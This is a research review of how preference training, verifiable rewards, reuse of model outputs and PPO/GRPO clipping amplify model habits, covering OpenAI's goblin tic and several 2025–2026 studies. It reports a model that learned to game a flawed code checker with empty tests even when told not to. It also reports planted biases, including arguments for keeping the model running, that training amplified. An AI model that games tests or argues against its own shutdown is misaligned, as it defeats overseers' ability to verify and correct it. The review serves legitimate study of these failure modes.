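Language models write part of their own training data. Before reinforcement learning starts, the SFT model usually writes the responses that judges compare. Afterwards, developers often fine-tune later models on the trained policy's responses. Either kind of reuse can strengthen a habit that no judge favored.

### When the better responses share a habit

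Suppose a model tends to mention AI in its good answers but not in its bad ones. Judges who care only about quality will mostly choose answers that mention AI, and their labels won't record that quality was the reason. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a model in *Alignment Tampering* to test how RLHF would affect it.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on synthetic examples in which the better responses contained the word "AI" and the worse ones did not. The fine-tuned model used the word in 42.4% of its responses to prompts that included a certain common phrase and in 11.8% of its responses to other prompts.

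The model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41.21% of pairs only the chosen response contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. GPT-4.1 was not favoring the word itself, since it chose the response without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two responses had similar content. Human judges showed a similar pattern. Twenty crowdworkers picked the best and worst responses for about 1,000 prompts. In 36.05% of cases only the best response contained the keyword, and in 1.31% only the worst one did.

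A reward model that could detect only the keyword would fit GPT-4.1's labels by adding 5.8 points for it, the log-odds of 41.21 to 0.12. A real reward model can also learn to recognise quality, so the keyword explains much less of the labelling. Hahm and colleagues' reward model still learned a bonus for the keyword. When two responses had similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, by 0.61 points on average.

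Optimisation amplified the habit. On 500 test prompts, the share of responses with the keyword rose from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and DPO. Best-of-N raised it from 20% to 60% as N went from 1 to 16. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the source dataset contain the special phrase, so PPO and DPO must have spread the habit to ordinary prompts. The responses also got better, and GPT-4.1 increasingly preferred them to the starting model's, so a developer who tracked only that win rate would have concluded that training was successful.

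The researchers repeated the procedure with nine other biases, including sexism, populism, promotion of Tesla or Nike, and arguments for keeping the model running. They tested these only with best-of-N, which made all nine more common.

### Separating the reward model's bias from the policy's

The policy could have come to use the word "AI" more often because the reward model rewarded the word, or because the policy's better responses happened to contain it. To rule out the first cause, Hahm and colleagues ran best-of-N with four public reward models that had no connection to the biased data. When two responses had similar content, these models scored the one with "AI" higher only 13% to 30% of the time, but the word still became more common as N grew.

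The scores of one of the four, a Skywork model, show why. It scored responses with the keyword 4.5 points lower than otherwise similar ones. But among the policy's own samples, responses with the keyword scored 31 points higher than those without it, because they were much better in other respects. The covariance condition depends only on the overall reward advantage of responses with a habit, whatever its source.

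The team's own reward model had a similar imbalance. Among the policy's samples, responses with the keyword scored about 8.5 points higher than those without it. When the content was similar, the difference was only 0.61 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of responses, but most of the advantage evidently came from quality.

Varying the quality gap gave consistent results. When a starting model's keyword responses were only slightly better than its other responses, best-of-16 still raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When a model's two kinds of response were about equally good, the share did not rise, and GPT-4.1 rejected the response with the keyword more often than it chose it.

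The last test isolated the effect of the labels. The researchers fitted reward models to the biased pairs and used them to train ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose better responses did not favour the keyword. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the keyword's share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. So biased labels can increase keyword use in a model that never had the correlation, though the increase was far smaller than in the original experiment, which used different base models and stopping points. In a separate best-of-N test, biased pairs began to have this effect when they made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset.

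Collecting new labels on the improved policy's responses eventually weakens the reward for the keyword habit. After the first round of PPO, nearly every response contained the keyword, so most of the new pairs had it in both responses and carried no information about it. By the fifth round, pairs with the keyword in only the chosen response had fallen from 41% of the data to 17%. Each round restarted PPO from the original model, and in the fifth the habit grew much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly.

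### How often quality and habits go together

Hahm and colleagues built the correlation into their starting model, and they say it is an open question whether it occurs naturally. Their main experiment is also an extreme case, since they deliberately made the responses without the keyword unhelpful or harmful. Few SFT models have such a large gap in quality between answers with a particular verbal habit and answers without it.

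Weaker correlations are probably common. Fein and colleagues found small correlations between reward and the styles of particular models in every reward model they tested. There is also some direct evidence about individual words, such as "delve" and "underscore", which chatbots are known for overusing. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued 9,853 biomedical abstracts. The pretrained version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the instruction-tuned version 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9.

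The instruction-tuned version then wrote many abstracts from the same notes. Juzek and Ward chose 30 pairs of these abstracts. The two in each pair were similar in length, but one contained many of the overused words and the other contained few. People preferred the abstract with more overused words in 52.4% of about 4,000 ratings.

This is a natural example of a habit that comes with preferred responses, but the link is weak. In the pairs that Hahm's team built, when only one response had the keyword, that response won 99.7% of the time. The win rate here is 52.4%, which implies a reward gap of about 0.1. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of such an abstract by 2.6. Typical pairs would show a smaller preference, because these 30 pairs had the largest differences in vocabulary. The raters may like the words, or the abstracts that contain them may be better in other ways. A reward model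 could learn the habit in either case.

Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the overuse, but their study does not establish this. Llama's instruction-tuned version also went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the example responses used in SFT may already have overused these words.

Developers can also create a strong correlation by accident. The OLMo 3 preference pairs set a strong model's responses against a weak one's. The strong model's responses were both better and more sycophantic, so the labels rewarded sycophancy along with quality.

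### OpenAI's goblins

A habit that was rewarded in training can also return through the data used for later fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in ChatGPT, whose models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the words became still more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again to see where they appeared.

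Mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions to be playful could explain some of this gap even if training played no part, so OpenAI also examined the rewards.

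OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is a positive reward tilt, although OpenAI did not publish its size. OpenAI did not establish whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or the playfulness it was designed to encourage. A response with a goblin in it is probably more playful than one without, so the goblins may have accompanied playfulness as "AI" accompanied quality in Hahm's experiment. Replacing the creature with another joke in otherwise identical responses would distinguish the two explanations.

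OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that use of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The starting rate was much lower without the prompt. OpenAI inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. That inference is reasonable, but a different reward that applied under both conditions could have had the same effect. OpenAI reports no training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether that reward caused the rise.

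The rest of the explanation is a feedback loop. The policy produces more creatures because responses containing them earn higher reward, some of those responses become SFT data, and training on them strengthens the habit. There is less evidence for these later steps. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The words were certainly in the data, but OpenAI inferred their effect on the model.

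GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. The SFT data may have carried the habit forward, or the new model may have learned it again from the Nerdy reward, if that reward was still in use. OpenAI does not say whether it was, but GPT-5.5's training began before the company found the cause.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 used creature words less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, as quoted on software developer Willison's blog (2026). Such an instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's underlying tendency. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession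 Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (5 May 2026) lists one user's recent examples from ChatGPT, such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin."

### When a habit escapes its prompt

The spread beyond the Nerdy prompt is the most surprising step in OpenAI's account, and an experiment on smaller models suggests that this spread depends on earlier training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach models to mention goblins under one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other system prompts.

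Models trained only under a persona prompt rarely mentioned goblins under other prompts. Across three persona prompts, the models mentioned goblins in an average of 63.8% of responses under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. When the researchers used the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap was similar, at 61.9 percentage points.

The result changed if the model had already learned to mention goblins without any system prompt. After that first stage, its goblin rate was about 40% under the personas and 46% under other prompts. Further training under a persona raised these rates to 73% and 68%. Under other prompts, that was a rise of 22 points, whereas the same training had almost no effect there in a fresh model.

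Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a default persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, and that training changes this persona more when the training prompt resembles the default. In support, they found that habits stayed more confined when the model's internal activity under the training prompt differed more from its activity with no system prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four behaviours.

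If OpenAI's models already had a slight general tendency to mention goblins, perhaps from recycled SFT data, rewards under the Nerdy prompt would have been more likely to increase goblin mentions under all prompts. The experiment can't confirm this, because it trained by imitation on responses that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward favoured responses with goblins only on average.

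However, reinforcement learning can carry a behaviour beyond the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on coding problems with a flawed checker that the model could pass by supplying its own empty test. The trained model cheated this way in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it.

A modified KL penalty limited the spread in the goblin experiment. It applied only to the model's responses without a system prompt, which left the model free to change under the training prompt. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 39.4% of responses under other prompts. With the penalty, that rate was 4.5%, and the rate under the training prompt did not fall.

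### Reusing outputs with and without selection

Imitation alone does not explain the final step of OpenAI's loop, in which training on its own outputs makes a model more prone to a tic. A model that perfectly matched its training data would mention goblins only as often as the model that generated the data.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested repeated imitation by giving models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. In each round they trained a new copy of the initial model on responses from the previous round's model. The traits mostly held steady or faded, in some runs over 20 rounds. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials.

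The rare increases were also fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in runs that began with 24 examples of the trait but nearly vanished in runs that began with 26. In one run where it grew, the model eventually produced little except lucky emojis. Other researchers have found more growth. Roe and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-2's political bias increased over successive rounds, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites work in which retraining amplified social biases.

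Selecting which outputs to reuse changes the outcome. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a model that trains only on its own selected outputs. In each round it generates K candidates, and a judge picks one with a probability proportional to exp(r). When K is large, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, the distribution is

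π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( t · r(y) )

This is the optimal RLHF policy with the starting model π_0 as the reference model and β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection and imitation therefore have the same effect as optimising with β = 0.1, although no reinforcement learning takes place.

Suppose 1% of responses mention a goblin and each of those scores 0.5 points above the rest. If each training example is selected from many candidates, one round of training raises the rate to 1.6%, and ten rounds raise it to 60%. With only two candidates per selection, ten rounds raise it to about 8%. If half of every round's training data comes from the starting model, the rate levels off at about 2.6%, even with many candidates. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that mixing in such reference data can keep the model within a bounded distance of the starting model. Their proofs assume that each new model fits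 its data perfectly, and their experiments used simple synthetic data and small images, so the exact rates may not hold for language models.

Preference training on a model's own outputs can also make its traits grow steadily. Roe and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO in which the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. Traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the initial model. The labels always favoured the newer model, which gave its traits an advantage that real judges might not give them.

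These results suggest that reused SFT data mainly carried the goblin mentions from one model to the next, while their increase came from rewards or from how OpenAI selected responses for reuse. OpenAI does not describe that selection. Filtering out creature words should help in either case, because the habit is visible in the text. Filtering would be less reliable for opinions, since Roe and colleagues cite evidence that beliefs can pass between models through training data that never mentions them.

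## Which pretraining patterns grow under checkable rewards

A checkable reward avoids the biases of judges and reward models, but it gives every correct response the same score regardless of style, so habits from pretraining can grow.

To show that a pattern comes from pretraining, researchers need to know the pretraining data, which most developers do not publish. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained small models from scratch on public datasets.

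### One format displaces the others

Most of their mixtures combined general mathematical text with one or more of three sets of solved problems, each in a format that a simple text search can identify.

| Dataset | Solved problems | Format of the solutions | Model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function that always has the same name | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags | Mixtral 8x7B |
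| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose with a boxed answer | Llama 3.1 405B |

The researchers then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets answered in a mix of formats at first. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), it switched to the TinyGSM format for almost every answer. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period.

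Style within a format also became more uniform. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the description at the top of each function, but settled on one kind during PPO. The choice does not affect what the function computes, so the reward did not directly favor either kind.

### Neither frequency nor accuracy reliably predicts the winner

With rewards of 1 and 0, a format's average reward is its accuracy. Under the covariance condition, the more accurate of two formats should then gain on the other, even if it starts out rarer. This happened in one run by Zhao and colleagues, who pretrained a small model on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. When reinforcement learning began, 62% of the model's answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% were in the more accurate TinyGSM format. Within an epoch, the TinyGSM format had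 become dominant.

The TinyGSM format took over more completely than the objective requires. Suppose that on some problem TinyGSM solutions are right 40% of the time and OpenMathInstruct1 solutions 20%. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy drops the wrong solutions and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, 0.28 × 0.4 to 0.62 × 0.2. TinyGSM would then supply 47% of the solutions in these two formats, rather than nearly all of them. Learning one way to start every answer is probably easier for a real network than learning a separate mix for each problem, so a format that earns more reward on average can take over on every problem.

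The second run does not fit the prediction. The researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight copies. The new model started with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM was still the more accurate format, but this time OpenMathInstruct1 became the dominant one. The final model was less accurate than the one from the first run, and its accuracy fell near the end of training.

Two models with nearly the same starting mix settled on opposite formats, so the extra pretraining must have changed something besides the mix. It may have affected how quickly the model improves within each format, but the researchers did not test this. Chance is a less likely explanation, because models trained with GRPO settled on the same format as those trained with PPO in both cases. In the second case, accuracy under GRPO also collapsed and never recovered.

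### Model size and the KL penalty

When a larger model, with one billion parameters, was trained on all three datasets, it came to favor prose instead, although prose was the rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. It also finished with higher accuracy than the small model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in prose, while the small one depended on simple code. Researchers who run pilots on a small model may therefore learn that one habit will take over in a larger one, but not which habit.

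Under PPO, the KL penalty made a difference only when it was fairly strong. Weights of 0 and 0.001 gave similar results, but with a weight of 0.01, the small model trained on all three datasets kept some of its prose solutions and reached about the same accuracy. Under GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM-style solutions even at 0.01, perhaps because the software applied the penalty differently for the two algorithms.

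The stronger penalty, with a weight of 0.01, also kept pass@64 stable. Pass@64 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. At a weight of 0.001, it fell slightly by the end of training even though single-attempt accuracy had risen. Losing a format can cause such a fall if some problems are easier to solve in that format.

Expert iteration, which sampled 64 solutions per problem and fine-tuned on the correct ones, produced only a mild shift towards one format and gave lower accuracy than PPO. Each round restarted from the pretrained model, which the researchers think slowed the shift. Restarting also mostly prevented traits from growing in Roe and colleagues' repeated DPO experiments.

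### When growth reflects a better choice of strategy

The training questions in the *Echo Chamber* runs described above were all grade-school word problems, so one format could work for all of them. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used two types of problem that call for different strategies. Both involve arithmetic on 11 numbers with scrambled names. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a series of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the operations and the result and must find the starting number.

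The researchers used SFT to train three versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B on two ways of reasoning. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems. Backward reasoning undoes them from last to first, which suits inversion problems. One version learned only forward reasoning, another only backward, and the third learned both, with the two assigned to problems at random.

The mixed, forward-only and backward-only models all solved about 80% of short problems after SFT. GRPO on longer problems then raised the mixed model's accuracy to at least 95%, while the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Within about 40 training steps, the mixed model had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems.

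When evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of responses using forward reasoning rose or fell to match. In the 90% case, it grew from about half of all responses to about 90%. The model was almost perfectly accurate in all three cases, so it must still have been using backward reasoning on the rare inversion problems. Someone who tracked only the overall share could mistake the increase for a bias toward forward reasoning.

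Training has amplified a bias if a pattern also grows on problems where it doesn't help. A rise in the pattern's overall frequency is not enough to show this. By this standard, the takeover by OpenMathInstruct1 was a bias, because its format displaced a more accurate one. The first takeover by TinyGSM is harder to classify, since switching to the more accurate format was an improvement. The idea that training selects good strategies also cannot explain every case, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite work in which pretraining patterns grew under spurious rewards.

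Researchers can also check whether a habit is useful by imposing it on the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Over 16 attempts, the base model began its answers in 15.6 different ways on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and it used "Wait" 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3.

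Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training, so the opening evidently steers the model towards better solutions. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Using "Wait" more often is therefore not useful in itself, though the word may still help where the trained model produces it without the rule.

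### Primacy bias

The mixed model in *Select and Improve* improved quickly because SFT had already taught it both strategies. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when earlier training has neglected something the model later needs. Here, "primacy bias" means a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first, even when this hinders later learning.

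In the first experiment, the researchers pretrained a network on images of handwritten digits. The i-th most common digit appeared with probability proportional to 1/i^s, so a larger s makes the data more skewed. With s = 1.2, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the images and the rarest 2.6%. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for naming the right digit.

When this second stage used mostly common digits, or all digits equally, pass@k on test images fell. Training mostly on rare digits raised pass@k at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common ones. Networks that began GRPO with random weights showed no such decline. With more skewed pretraining, the network also took longer to learn the rare digits and changed fewer of its weights.

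Nguyen and colleagues attribute the delay to the network's features, the internal patterns it uses to tell images apart. Pretraining shaped these features for common digits, and later training barely changes them. A lack of rewards could also cause much of the delay. If a network gives the correct rare digit a probability of 1%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of including a correct answer. For a network that guesses at random among ten digits, the chance is 81%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that the reasoning problems most in need of a new approach provide no learning signal.

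### Near-linear updates around the starting model

A network that learns without changing its features much is said to be in the lazy regime. Its outputs f then stay close to a linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f_θ₀(x) describes how the output for x responds to a small change in each weight. It is fixed at the start, so training can only recombine sensitivities the network already has. The network learns tasks that fit those sensitivities faster than tasks that don't.

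Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way by comparing published models with their linear approximations. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the KL divergence between the real model and the approximation ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained with SFT, it was 12.7 and 17.9. The internal features of the reinforcement-learning models also changed much less than those of the SFT models.

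This is good evidence that the four models stayed close to their starting points, but not that reinforcement learning always has this effect. The SFT models had learned a new style of reasoning from examples, and a shorter SFT run might also have been nearly linear. A small change in the weights can still have large effects on behaviour. Zhang and colleagues generated about 96% of the tokens with the base model and took the rest from the trained model, at points where the two models' top choices differed. This recovered 90% of the gain in accuracy, because each token affects the ones generated after it.

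### Training only on hard problems

If easy problems dominate learning, one remedy is to train without them. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO on either a full mathematics dataset, only its easy problems, or only its hard ones. The table shows pass@128 on three benchmarks after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
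| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training only on hard problems preserved pass@128 better than the alternatives, but its gains over the starting model were small and came from single runs. With Llama 3.2 3B, hard-only training again beat training on all problems, but it left pass@128 below the starting model's on two of the three benchmarks. The researchers also classified problems by the accuracy of a model that had already trained on all of them. The hard set therefore consists of problems on which that training had worked badly, which favours the conclusion that hard problems are difficult to learn.

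Overall pass@128 fell when hard-only training of Qwen continued to 2,048 steps. It kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved, but the model lost the ability to solve some easier ones. A benchmark average can therefore hide gains on hard problems when the model gets worse on easier ones.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

This result bears on a dispute over whether checkable rewards teach models new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recounts that Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025, on the grounds that base models catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 80%. That is a large gain on a single attempt, but the base model already had a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

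Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on AIME. Training almost doubled accuracy on a single attempt, but pass@256 was 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Sharpening the base model's distribution, by raising the probability of each response to the fourth power and rescaling, did not reproduce the gain in single-attempt accuracy. The hybrid that borrowed 4% of its tokens reached a pass@256 of 67.5%, significantly above the trained model, so a model can make the useful choices that training adds without losing as much variety as the trained model did.

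Controlled experiments also provide good evidence that RL can produce new abilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time. They set problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the token limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it solved some of them within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that combine several rules in one step. Qwen3-4B learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits and applied one that was neither shown nor needed in its training.

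The shortcuts still depended on pretraining, emerging reliably only if the data contained long chains of simplifying steps. Few developed when the same number of steps appeared mostly in isolation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise identifies the composition of pretraining data, rather than model size, as the main factor in whether early reinforcement learning succeeds.

Qu argues that the answer to this dispute depends on what the starting model can do. In one test, models learned two operations on strings of digits almost perfectly but never saw them combined. Qwen3 1.7B solved none of the combined problems in 64 attempts at each, and GRPO did not help. After SFT on 100 combined examples, its single-attempt accuracy was 6%, and GRPO raised this to 45%. Pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%, so GRPO did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.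 Gemma 3 1B improved without such examples, apparently because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems by itself.

Most of the evidence fits the view that checkable rewards can build new combinations of existing skills if the policy occasionally succeeds, but mostly make success more reliable when it already succeeds often. Likewise, a better habit cannot displace a worse one unless it sometimes appears in the rollouts.

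Both effects can occur in a single model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games and then used GRPO on puzzles with one correct line of play. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already favoured. On harder ones, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also more often strengthened the model's most probable wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three. The wrong move earned no reward on those puzzles, so its growth probably came from patterns that had earned reward on other puzzles.

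## Bias in the update rule itself

When a model is trained with checkable rewards, a habit can become more common because it led to correct answers on other problems. This can also happen when the rewards carry no information about the answers, because PPO and GRPO do not treat all tokens and responses equally when they turn rewards into updates.

### How clipping holds back rare tokens

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from the same batch of rollouts, with a limit on how far each token's probability can move. If ρ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at the start of the batch, and A is the advantage, the token contributes

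min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

to the objective. The clip function moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it, and ε is usually 0.2. When A is positive, updates raise the token's probability until ρ passes 1.2. Beyond that point the expression is constant, so its gradient is zero. When A is negative, updates lower the probability until ρ falls below 0.8.

Because the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's starting probability, a token at 0.6 can gain 0.12 before its gradient becomes zero, and one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so the gains compound, but the rare token needs 23 batches of maximum gain to pass 0.6. A token that starts above 0.83 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

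*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the tokens that hit the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2. Many of these tokens are transition words that begin a new reasoning step, according to *DLER* (2025). *Part I* (2025) describes the result as a feedback loop, in which common patterns become more common, so the rollouts contain fewer alternatives, which makes the common patterns more common still.

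*DAPO*'s remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. The rare token can then reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 in one batch, and needs 17 batches instead of 23. When the team added Clip-Higher to its training of Qwen2.5-32B, the policy's entropy stayed higher and its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 36% to 38%. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the gain is less than one question and comes from a single sequence of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, found that Clip-Higher delayed the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it.

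### Rewards assigned by coin flip

Researchers can study the update rule separately from the reward by training a model on meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. In one run, they gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The table compares this run with others on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model initially scored 49.4%.

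| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Most of these rewards still contain some information, although the coin flip contains none. For example, a response can match a particular wrong answer only if it reaches a readable conclusion, and many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones.

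Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code in its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Before training with coin-flip rewards, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. Training raised the share with code to 95.6%. Forcing the model, before this training, to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, so greater use of code could account for much of the gain from training.

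The result did not carry over to other model families. With coin-flip rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which helps only if that tendency is a good one. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. The Llama models they checked wrote no code. A coin-flip reward cannot favour the more accurate format, as the reward could in the *Echo Chamber* experiments, where one pretraining format displaced the others.

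### Clipping as the source of the gain

With coin-flip rewards, the advantage is zero on average, so the upward and downward pushes on a token would cancel out without clipping. Once a token's ratio is above 1.2, clipping blocks the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below 0.8, it does the reverse. On average, clipping therefore pulls the token back towards its old probability.

If a token's probability starts at 0.02, this pull lowers it when it rises above 0.024 and raises it when it falls below 0.016. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper threshold would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The pull can therefore only raise that token's probability, when it falls below 0.68, so common tokens gain probability on average.

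Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. One deleted it from the code, and the other two made only one update per batch. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training, along with the share of answers containing code. Without it, the average probability stayed about the same and accuracy did not reliably improve. But when they deleted clipping from the code and repeated the run with other random seeds, some runs reached high accuracy. They called the mechanism a conjecture in the original paper but presented it as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

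### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, even though the excerpt often left out the actual question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems from a 2025 benchmark.

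Results on AIME fit this explanation. Coin-flip rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete 20% of truncated problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025.

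They also trained Qwen on random arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. This is good evidence that the gain from random rewards depends on the problems used, but long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to Qwen. For example, a habit of writing code that never runs may help little with such calculations.

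Wu and colleagues accept that clipping causes the amplification. Clipping favours tokens with very high probability, such as those in a memorised answer. It has almost no net effect on tokens with a probability near 0.5, which are common in the new arithmetic problems. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mostly about whether clipping strengthens a way of reasoning or the recall of particular answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the recall explanation, tracing the gains to a switch from reasoning to memorisation in particular layers. However, it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion.

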